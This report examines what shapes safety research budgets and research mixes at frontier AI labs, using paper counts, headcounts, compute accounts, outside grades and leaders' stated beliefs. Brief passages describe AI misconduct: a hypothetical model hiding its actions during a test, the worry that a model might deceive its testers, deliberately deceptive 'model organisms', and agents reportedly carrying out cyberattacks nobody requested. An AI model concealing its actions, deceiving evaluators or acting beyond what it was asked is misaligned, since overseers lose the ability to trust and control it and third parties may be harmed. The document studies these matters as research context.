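# What Determines Safety Research Priorities Inside Frontier AI Labs

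## What safety research is and what it competes for inside a lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its output is useful. This takes very large amounts of compute, the chip capacity that a lab needs to train, study and run its models. The lab sells access to the trained model as a chatbot, a coding tool or a service for other companies' software. Frontier labs also employ researchers who try to make the models less dangerous. Each lab largely decides for itself how many of these researchers to employ, how many chips to give them and which problems they work on, and these decisions differ between labs.

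Most of the public evidence about those choices comes from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, and Meta, which owns Facebook, offer a contrast. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades also cover governance, transparency and risk assessment, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean a large research effort.

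### What counts as safety research

Safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a model pursues goals that nobody intended. Capability research aims to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, is only one part of safety research, because a model that helps a user build a weapon is aligned with that user and still dangerous. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) therefore uses a wider definition, counting a lab's paper as safety research if the work could help to develop AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident.

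A lab also does safety work that is operations rather than research. Software filters screen conversations for signs of misuse, staff review what the filters flag, and the company closes the accounts of users who break its rules. Designing a better filter is research, but running it every day is not. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish statements of how they use their chips, with a separate line for misuse filters. In the paper's hypothetical sample statement, the filters take 4 percent of compute and research with minimal effect on capability takes another 4 percent, so counting both as research would double the apparent research effort.

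Safety research includes lines of work that differ a good deal in what they need and whom they help. Research on human feedback looks for better ways to train models on people's judgments of their output, including output too difficult for people to judge unaided. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by finding the pattern of activity that corresponds to a particular concept. Robustness research tries to limit how badly a model behaves when it meets unusual inputs or users who are trying to trick it. Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Labs connect these tests to decisions through a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Researchers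 also create model organisms (a term borrowed from biology), which are models deliberately given a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study the flaw and try out remedies. Delaney and colleagues list several smaller lines of work, including unlearning (removing a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks) and methods for limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do.

### Human feedback and the boundary with capability research

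These definitions are hardest to apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The lab uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would like an answer. It then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Researchers initially developed RLHF as a safety technique, as Delaney and colleagues point out, but it also makes a model more likely to respond helpfully to a request. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT and of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

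The label "safety research" does little to separate safety work from product work, as the labs' own descriptions of RLHF, collected in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), show. OpenAI wrote that the technique made its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Google presented it as a way to improve Bard, its chatbot at the time. Anthropic's alignment researchers used it to make assistants both more helpful and more harmless.

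There is a fair case for leaving RLHF out of a count of safety research, because a lab with no interest in catastrophic risk would still pay for it. RLHF trains models to be helpful and reduces insults and similar behaviour, which companies want to avoid anyway, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Its protection may also be shallow. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* argues that this type of safety training makes refusals more likely but leaves the model able to produce harmful content when given the right trigger.

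Excluding all research on human feedback would go too far, though, because some of it can't improve products yet. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, to help people supervise models that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues consider debate too immature to help with current systems. They put it in the same category as RLHF, and that category holds 31 of the 80 papers in their collection, so dropping it would remove more than a third of the safety research they found.

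In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such judgments with a measurement. They took the scores of several dozen models on a dozen capability tests and used the single dimension along which the models differed most as a general capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking on that score. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test often used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so by this measure the two alignment tests behave much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues would reserve the term "safety research" for goals that are empirically separable from general capability gains, and they use "safetywashing"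 to mean passing off those general gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues' method is good at exposing weak measures of safety but less suited to sorting projects. The two tests reward answers that people like, which a more capable model tends to give anyway. As Ren and colleagues concede, the tests also hardly cover the rare, dangerous failures that alignment researchers say they care about. Strictly requiring safety gains to be separable from capability gains would also give no credit to a project that prevented a real harm and happened to make the model more useful. Newer training methods make separation harder still. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that uses a single reward for both safety and helpfulness, so the model learns to give as much help as is safe when a request has both innocent and harmful uses. The computing power used for that training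 can't be divided into a safety part and a capability part.

Anyone measuring safety research has to decide how to count work that also advances capability. Delaney and colleagues include a paper if it is relevant to safe development, even if it is also commercially useful. Anthropic used a narrower rule when it estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the company classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Dean and Larsen are stricter still and classify any work with a positive effect on capability as capability work.

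Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute. It spends two on safety work that doesn't affect capability, three on work that mainly improves safety but helps capability a little, five on work that improves both equally, and ninety on capability research. Safety research takes 10 percent of research compute under the widest rule, 5 percent under Anthropic's if mainly-safety work counts as safety, and 2 percent under Dean and Larsen's. Each rule suits a purpose. Dean and Larsen want to verify that a lab has slowed its capability research, so they worry that a lab will hide such research under a safety label. They admit that a crisp definition is hard, and think the exact wording matters little as long as it prevents this. For explaining why a lab's safety effort rises or falls, using the same rule throughout matters more than which rule is chosen.

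### The scarce inputs

The tradeoff between safety research and a lab's other work is easiest to see in compute. A chip running an interpretability experiment can't also be training a stronger model or answering a customer's question. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes this as an identity, *x* + *s* + *i* = 1, where *x* is the share of compute used for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for serving customers, so any increase in *s* must reduce *x* or *i*.

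The effect of giving safety research more compute depends on whether it comes from customers or capability research. Gan's scenario starts with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent with customers. It covers the 18 months between the automation of coding and an AI system that outperforms the top human experts. If customers give up one percentage point, that system arrives on schedule and customers get less service. If capability research gives it up, the system arrives 0.11 months later, or about three days. The starting shares and the rate at which research slows when it loses chips are assumptions, so the three-day delay is an illustration rather than a forecast.

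Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that the competition for compute is real. Gan quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Customers want more than the company can supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. More compute for one use does not always mean less for another. Anthropic warns investors that dedicated infrastructure may be poorly suited to its needs, and every lab has some chips sitting idle as spares or in newly delivered racks. A lab can also buy more compute, but Anthropic orders most of its supply well ahead under multi-year contracts, so its pool is close to fixed over a few months.

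Skilled people are a separate constraint. Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some of the research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Gan similarly assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated chips, since it comes from sources such as studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. In his scenario, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Many people who can do safety research could probably do capability research too, and a manager can move them across without changing the lab's headcount.

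Leaders' attention is harder to observe. Senior executives settle disputes over chips and decide whether a worrying test result should hold up a release, and a finding that never reaches them is unlikely to affect either decision. No set of accounts records the hours they spend on safety research, so outsiders have to infer their attention from reporting lines, the decisions themselves and what former employees say.

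Researchers also need permission to publish, without which outsiders can neither check their work nor build on it. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a lab might not publish. A paper on robustness can help attackers defeat a defence, and a technique that makes models both safer and more capable is useful to competitors and foreign governments. Sometimes nobody wants to take the time to write the paper. Lennart Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passes on reports from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand and rests on personal acquaintance. The restrictions on outside evaluators are better documented. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D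 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

### Share, mix and cause

This report seeks to explain two quantities, a lab's safety share and its research mix. The safety share is the fraction of the lab's compute, staff or published output that goes to safety research. The choice of measure matters because a lab could easily assign a tenth of its researchers but only a twentieth of its chips to safety. If safety research keeps the same chips while the lab's total compute doubles, its share of compute halves even though nothing was cut. The research mix is how the lab divides its safety effort among lines of work such as interpretability and evaluations. A lab that moves twenty of its fifty safety researchers from interpretability to evaluations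 changes its mix but not its safety share of staff.

A lab's stated priorities can differ from its spending, and the spending itself can be hard to interpret. Anthropic describes itself in its listing papers as "first and foremost a research lab". From this and the unmet demand from customers, Gan infers that the company values a unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn by selling it. The statement and the spending agree here, but "research" covers both safety and capability, so the comparison doesn't show how the company weighs one against the other. A lab may also be sincere about safety even if it devotes only a small share of its compute to it. Anthropic says that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities, and research budgets don't include the cost of such delays.

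A determinant is a factor that, if it changed, would change the safety share or the research mix. Imagine a lab called Calder, which gives 5 percent of its research compute to safety. In March, Calder's researchers catch a model hiding its actions during a test. That month, a large bank agrees to buy Calder's service if it can inspect the results of safety evaluations. By June, the safety share of research compute has risen to 9 percent, with most of the increase going to evaluations. Calder's chief executive credits the discovery in March.

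The discovery and the contract both came before the increase, so the order of events cannot show which one caused it. That depends on what Calder would have done with only one of them. If the discovery alone would have brought the share to 6 percent and the contract alone to 8, both are determinants, but the contract is the larger one, and the chief executive has left it out. If the contract alone would have produced the full 9 percent and the discovery alone nothing, the discovery did not determine the share, though it may still have affected the mix. If either event alone would have been enough to produce the full increase, removing just one changes nothing. Calder would have stayed at 5 percent only if neither had happened, so the two have to be treated together.

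Nobody can repeat the events at Calder to test the two explanations, but some evidence would narrow the possibilities. A budget request from February would count against both. How Calder used the new chips is also informative, since the bank's condition accounts for more evaluations but hardly for a new model organism built to study concealment. A rival that signed a similar contract and made no such discovery would be a useful comparison if the two labs were otherwise alike, but labs seldom are. If Calder reclassified any of its RLHF work as safety research between March and June, that part of the increase would be a change in bookkeeping.

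## How much safety research labs do, and of what kind

The Calder example assumes that anyone can look up the lab's monthly safety share. Real frontier labs don't publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it from research papers, staff numbers and company accounts. Their estimates range from about 3 to 18 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they count.

### Topics of published papers

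The most detailed count of the research mix is out of date. Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for titles containing safety-related terms. A paper found only on the server counted if its first author listed one of the three labs as an affiliation. They then put each of the 80 papers into the category that fitted it best.

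| Line of research | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

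Among the smaller categories, research on power-seeking covers whether models tend to acquire resources or influence, and how to prevent it. Honest AI covers attempts to make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately. Safety by design means building systems with guarantees from the start, for instance through formal proofs of how they will behave. Multi-agent safety concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Control research develops ways to limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

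The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, human feedback, accounts for 39 percent, but it also includes training in which an AI system does some of the judging instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model checks answers against a written set of principles. The 39 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much research went into making chatbots more agreeable.

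The counts for the small categories depend heavily on how a few papers are classified. A paper that builds a deceptive model to test an interpretability tool could reasonably go under either model organisms or interpretability, and moving two such papers into model organisms would triple that category's count. A fault in the search code made Delaney and colleagues miss some relevant papers in their first version, which they corrected in September 2024. More fundamentally, they counted only the labs' safety papers, so their percentages show how safety research divides among topics but not how much of the labs' research is about safety. The percentages also give a short paper by two people the same weight as one that occupied a large team for a year.

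Newer evidence on the mix comes mostly from lists of teams and topics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a survey in which OpenAI names groups working on oversight and control, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals), automating alignment research, and several kinds of evaluation and interpretability. Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers covers both control and model organisms. These two topics had produced one paper in total by mid-2024, so the mix has probably broadened. Neither list includes multi-agent safety. But a list of teams doesn't show how large they are, and a team can change direction without changing its name. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of more practical methods, a change that wouldn't show up in a count by category.

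All these categories concern the model itself more than the products built on it. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for research on what happens after release. They collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies (the three labs above plus Meta and Microsoft). They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact). Only 4 percent of corporate papers matched. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while work on bias in models declined.

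Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial motives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own product. Universities have no such product to protect, yet their figure was only 6 percent. Strauss and colleagues explain this by saying that academics can't get the data. Companies keep the records of how people use their models, so university researchers may be unable to study these topics. That is plausible, but the percentages would look much the same if both groups found these topics less interesting. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and a company can study its deployed products closely without writing a paper. Some of the topics, such as copyright, fall outside safety research as Delaney and colleagues define it.

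### Safety's share of published research

Strauss and colleagues also counted papers on generative AI in general in the same collection, which gives a rough safety share of output. For the five companies, they list 383 safety and reliability papers and 2,157 papers on "all generative AI". If the general count includes the safety papers, the safety share is 18 percent. But their stated total of 9,439 papers equals the sum of the safety and general counts for companies and universities, which suggests that the general counts exclude safety papers. In that case the corporate share is 383 of 2,540, or 15 percent. The university share is 13 percent if the general count includes safety papers and 12 percent if it doesn't.

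The companies devote a slightly larger share of their published research to safety than the universities do. This could mean that they do proportionally more safety research, or that they keep more of their other research secret, which universities have little reason to do. The definition of safety research is also broad. It includes policy research and work on making products dependable, and a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, classified the papers under it.

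Lennart Finke's January 2026 count, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, tracks the share of each lab's published research that is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. He used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a trend line for each lab. OpenAI's safety share rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell, and Finke calls the decline "very robust".

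The decline needn't mean that Anthropic moved effort away from safety. Labs leave much of their capability research unpublished, so safety's share of their publications depends heavily on how much of that research they release. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, ten of them on safety. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and eight of the others, safety makes up half of its publications. If the next year it again publishes eight safety projects but 24 of the others, perhaps to attract customers, safety's share drops to a quarter, even though the mix of projects is the same. Finke recognises this possibility and suggests that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may have become more vocal.

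Comparisons between the three labs are weaker still, because a company chooses which blog posts to put on its front page, while an index of papers is closer to a complete record. Finke therefore thinks Google DeepMind's share reflects researchers' time better than the other two labs' shares do.

A separate count of safety papers helps interpret the Anthropic trend. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, kept the list of papers until July 2025, and Future of Life Institute staff then extended it to the end of May 2026. The list includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and excludes capability research, papers on hallucination and the documents that accompany new models.

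| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the safety share of its posts fell. If both counts are roughly right, Anthropic's other output grew even faster. The list has 22 papers from the top three labs combined in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. The first five months of 2026 were on pace for 48 over the full year.

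The list agrees fairly well with the older one. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers from a 31-month period, or about 31 a year, and the institute's list has 28 a year for 2023 and 2024. This is some evidence that neither search missed most of the literature, though the institute's staff may have applied the inclusion rule a little differently after taking over from Stein-Perlman. The yearly numbers for individual labs are too small for fine comparisons. OpenAI's drop from twelve papers to nine, for example, could come from three papers appearing a few weeks late.

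### Staff

Headcounts avoid the problem of unpublished work because they include researchers who don't publish. The best-known estimate is in Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Olson calls it "a rough estimate" and suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The figures in circulation come from Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, which gives Olson's count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

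This number is less reliable than its precision suggests. It is second-hand, and Mentat notes that the method is undisclosed and that the column doesn't define "safety role". The average also hides large differences between companies, with about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those two figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them. That would be surprisingly few for the two labs with the most safety papers, so the count may include different kinds of job at different companies.

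The definition can change the result severalfold. Consider an invented lab with 4,000 employees, 1,600 of whom are technical staff:

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of all employees | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 40 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Also people who design and run safety evaluations | 80 | 2% | 5% |
| Also engineers who build filters and other safeguards | 160 | 4% | 10% |
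| Also reviewers who check flagged conversations | 320 | 8% | does not apply |

The lab could truthfully report a safety share of 1 percent or 10 percent. The 8 percent figure is too high for a safety share of research because the reviewers do operations work, not research. To measure how a lab splits its research effort, it makes more sense to divide by technical staff than by all employees. Olson's figure, as reported, uses all employees. If 3,700 of those 11,000 people were technical staff, the same 373 would be about 10 percent of them. Including people who work on safety part of the time would raise the figure further, but a count of dedicated teams leaves them out.

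The safety share of a lab's employees also changes when the lab hires or loses staff outside research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs had grown within a year from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If the invented lab hired 1,000 salespeople, its 160 researchers, evaluators and safeguard engineers would fall from 4 to 3.2 percent of employees without anyone leaving.

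The labs could settle much of this by disclosing their safety staffing. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks each company roughly how many full-time technical staff work on each safety research team, with immediate product safety separated from longer-term research. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI reported three safety engineers and one person working on product safety, while OpenAI mentioned "multiple teams" but gave no number. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams in the next two rounds without giving numbers. Of the five companies that answered in 2026, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number.

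Z.ai's answers show that a count of safety staff means little without a fixed definition. The company, then called Zhipu, treated the matter as confidential in mid-2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams (post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant). In 2026 it reported "10+" for a single Safety Center that works on product safety. Z.ai may have halved its safety staff or may only have stopped counting the post-training team.

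Even a well-defined count goes out of date quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had left by August 2024. The departures alone don't show that the share of staff working on safety fell, since OpenAI could have hired replacements or moved the work to other teams.

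### Compute and money

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 contains unusually detailed accounts. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion was cost of revenue, meaning the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The breakdown has no separate line for safety research.

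The closest available figure is the estimate described earlier, that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Six percent of the whole $5.93 billion is about $356 million in half a year, or 4 percent of the company's total spending on compute. This is probably too high, because the $5.93 billion also pays for employees' everyday use of Claude and perhaps for large training runs that Anthropic doesn't class as research. But a wider definition of safety research than Anthropic's would give a larger amount. The week may also have been atypical, particularly if a big training run started or finished in it.

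By the same method, the accounts show that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, so this part of the budget grew almost fivefold in a year. If a safety programme had tripled its compute spending over that period, its share would still have fallen by nearly two fifths.

No other lab has released an equivalent figure for its own safety research, though they do announce funding for outside research. The Future of Life Institute lists $7.5 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion of it to be invested within a year of March 2026. An unstated share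 of that money will go to health research, and grants to outsiders don't measure how many chips OpenAI's own safety researchers can use.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's grades are the most widely reported comparison of the labs. Seven experts in AI and its governance read evidence the institute had gathered up to June 3, 2026 and graded nine companies in six areas. The institute averaged the grades and converted them to a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

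Published safety research is one of 37 indicators behind these scores. It falls under existential safety, where each expert decided how much weight to give it alongside a company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this area and Google DeepMind a D, while the other six companies failed. The experts found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three, which scored higher only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. Research therefore affects the grades, but the grades don't show how much of it a lab does.

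Disclosure also affects the scores. xAI fell in the ranking in the same round that it first failed to return the survey. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but a company that doesn't answer the survey gives them less evidence to assess. The experts also criticised the weakening of earlier pledges to pause development, which was the focus of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios quotes its chair, Max Tegmark: "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". The experts graded independently, but the institute chose the experts and the indicators.

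One expert objected to treating interpretability as the main technical strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. Another thought alignment was also inadequate as a main strategy, since some of the worst harms so far have come from models going along with users too readily. These are individual opinions, but they fit with Strauss and colleagues' finding that corporate research concentrates on the model and neglects its use.

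### What the measures support together

The two measures of input, staff and compute, roughly agree. Safety staff made up about 3.4 percent of employees at four labs, and safety research took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, or at most about 4 percent of all its compute by the calculation above. The estimates come from different people using different data, and the second comes from the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. Safety's share of published output is several times larger, at 15 to 18 percent, as one would expect if labs publish safety research more freely than capability research and if the definition of safety is wider. Paper counts are therefore a poor guide to the share of resources a lab gives to safety.

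The top three labs can't be reliably ranked by how much safety research they do. From January 2025 to May 2026, Anthropic published 28 papers on the Future of Life Institute's list, Google DeepMind 16 and OpenAI 14. By the reported headcounts, OpenAI employed more than half of the three labs' safety staff but produced about a quarter of these papers. OpenAI may publish less per researcher, or its 200 safety staff may include many people who don't do research. Because we don't know which, nobody has yet established that Anthropic does more safety research than OpenAI, and it is too early to explain why it would.

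xAI has no papers on the list and, by its own account, had four safety staff in mid-2025. The gap between xAI and these three labs would remain very large even if the three labs' headcounts were wrong by half, and a theory of what determines safety research should be able to explain it. Meta lies in between, with nine papers since 2023.

Changes over time are harder to measure. The number of safety papers has grown since 2023, and so have the labs, but no public data series tracks the share of staff or compute that any lab devotes to safety. For now, a claim that some event raised or lowered a lab's share has to be based on dated decisions, such as founding or closing a team or ordering researchers to move from one project to another.

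## Leaders' beliefs about AI risk

The labs have published far more about why they do safety research than about how much of it they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described how they expect AI to develop and based a research agenda on those expectations. If these beliefs guide decisions, then when leaders change their minds, the share of resources they give to safety or the mix of research they fund should change too. But a leader can be sincerely worried and still spend the money on something else, and some of the beliefs are convenient for a company that sells AI.

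### Four beliefs that can move a budget

Leaders who worry about AI can still want very different budgets. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent has more reason to fund safety research than one who puts it at 1 percent. Beliefs about how soon very capable AI will arrive mostly affect which safety research gets funded, since an early date favours methods that work on today's models over theory that may need another fifteen years. Leaders also disagree about how hard alignment is, and about whether their own lab must stay at the frontier to help. A leader who thinks staying at the frontier is necessary will protect capability research even when very worried, because they expect a lab that falls behind to lose its influence over how AI turns out.

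The effect of believing that alignment is hard is easy to get wrong. Suppose two chief executives, Reyes and Lund, agree on what an extra $100 million of safety research would achieve in each of three situations but disagree on which situation they are in:

| | Alignment is easy | Hard but solvable | Nearly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe without the extra research | 1% | 30% | 90% |
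| Risk with the extra research | 0.5% | 20% | 89% |
| Probability Reyes gives this situation | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Probability Lund gives this situation | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Reyes puts the overall risk at about 24 percent and expects the research to lower it by 5.3 percentage points. Lund puts the risk at about 69 percent and expects the research to lower it by 2.8 points. Although Lund is much more worried, Lund has about half as much reason to fund the research. Lund might prefer to spend the money on a campaign to stop AI development.

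### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a similar argument without the numbers. Anthropic thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade, and that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, people cannot control systems much more intelligent than themselves and so should not build them.

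Anthropic didn't know how hard alignment would be, so it spread its research across the possible scenarios. Better training methods help most if alignment is fairly easy. Research that checks whether models are aligned becomes more valuable as the problem gets harder, and if the problem is insoluble, this research would provide the evidence for persuading governments to halt development. Anthropic focused mainly on the intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to make the most difference.

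If Anthropic's safety research outside interpretability goes well, it will produce a model that passes even very hard tests of its behaviour. That model might be aligned or might be deceiving its testers, and it would be hard to tell which from more tests of the same kind. Anthropic therefore made what it called "a big, risky bet" on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

The same document argues that safety researchers need frontier models because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and methods such as debate work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow, and convincing evidence that large models are dangerous would have to come from large models. On this view, safety research requires capability research. Anthropic acknowledged that this approach could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

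By 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for interpretability research mainly on the grounds that powerful AI might arrive soon. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within five to ten years, which would be 2030 at the earliest. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small one might contain a billion. Amodei wrote that the company was increasing its effort and aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That deadline seems to be based on when he expected powerful AI, since his own forecast for the research was several years later.

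Amodei's views changed little over the following months. In January 2026 he published a long essay on AI's dangers, which Mowshowitz's newsletter review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found entirely consistent with his earlier statements. His position changed in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He also thought researchers could now make better use of extra time. Slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but current models could teach researchers a great deal. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted the time for more careful operations,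 alignment, interpretability and testing. Amodei now thought that the danger was greater and that a year of safety research could achieve more, and both changes favour doing more of that research.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small. Others who take the danger just as seriously think he underestimates the difficulty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that a year or two of work, even with AI doing much of it, would show with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. It would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

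### Google DeepMind's working assumptions

Google DeepMind has published the clearest link between beliefs and a research mix. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list four assumptions and what each implies for their work:

| Assumption | Consequence for the research |
|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental stops AI at human level | Use AI to help supervise AI, because human overseers won't be enough |
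| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to current training methods |
| Automated research could make progress accelerate sharply | Prepare to let AI do more of the safety work |
| Capabilities won't jump suddenly without a jump in compute or research effort | Test methods on each new generation of models, and leave far more capable systems for later |

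Different assumptions would lead to a different agenda. Shah and colleagues note that some approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. If they expected powerful AI in 2060, they would have much less reason to prefer methods that are ready sooner but less polished. If they expected sudden jumps in capability, they could learn less about future models by testing current ones.

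The April 2025 paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out honest mistakes by AI systems on the grounds that ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, should handle most of them. It also excludes harms that arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, because these often need new institutions that a developer can't create alone. This second exclusion fits the earlier count of papers, which found none on multi-agent safety. But that count ended in July 2024, before the paper appeared, so the paper's assumptions could be a later justification for a research mix that already existed.

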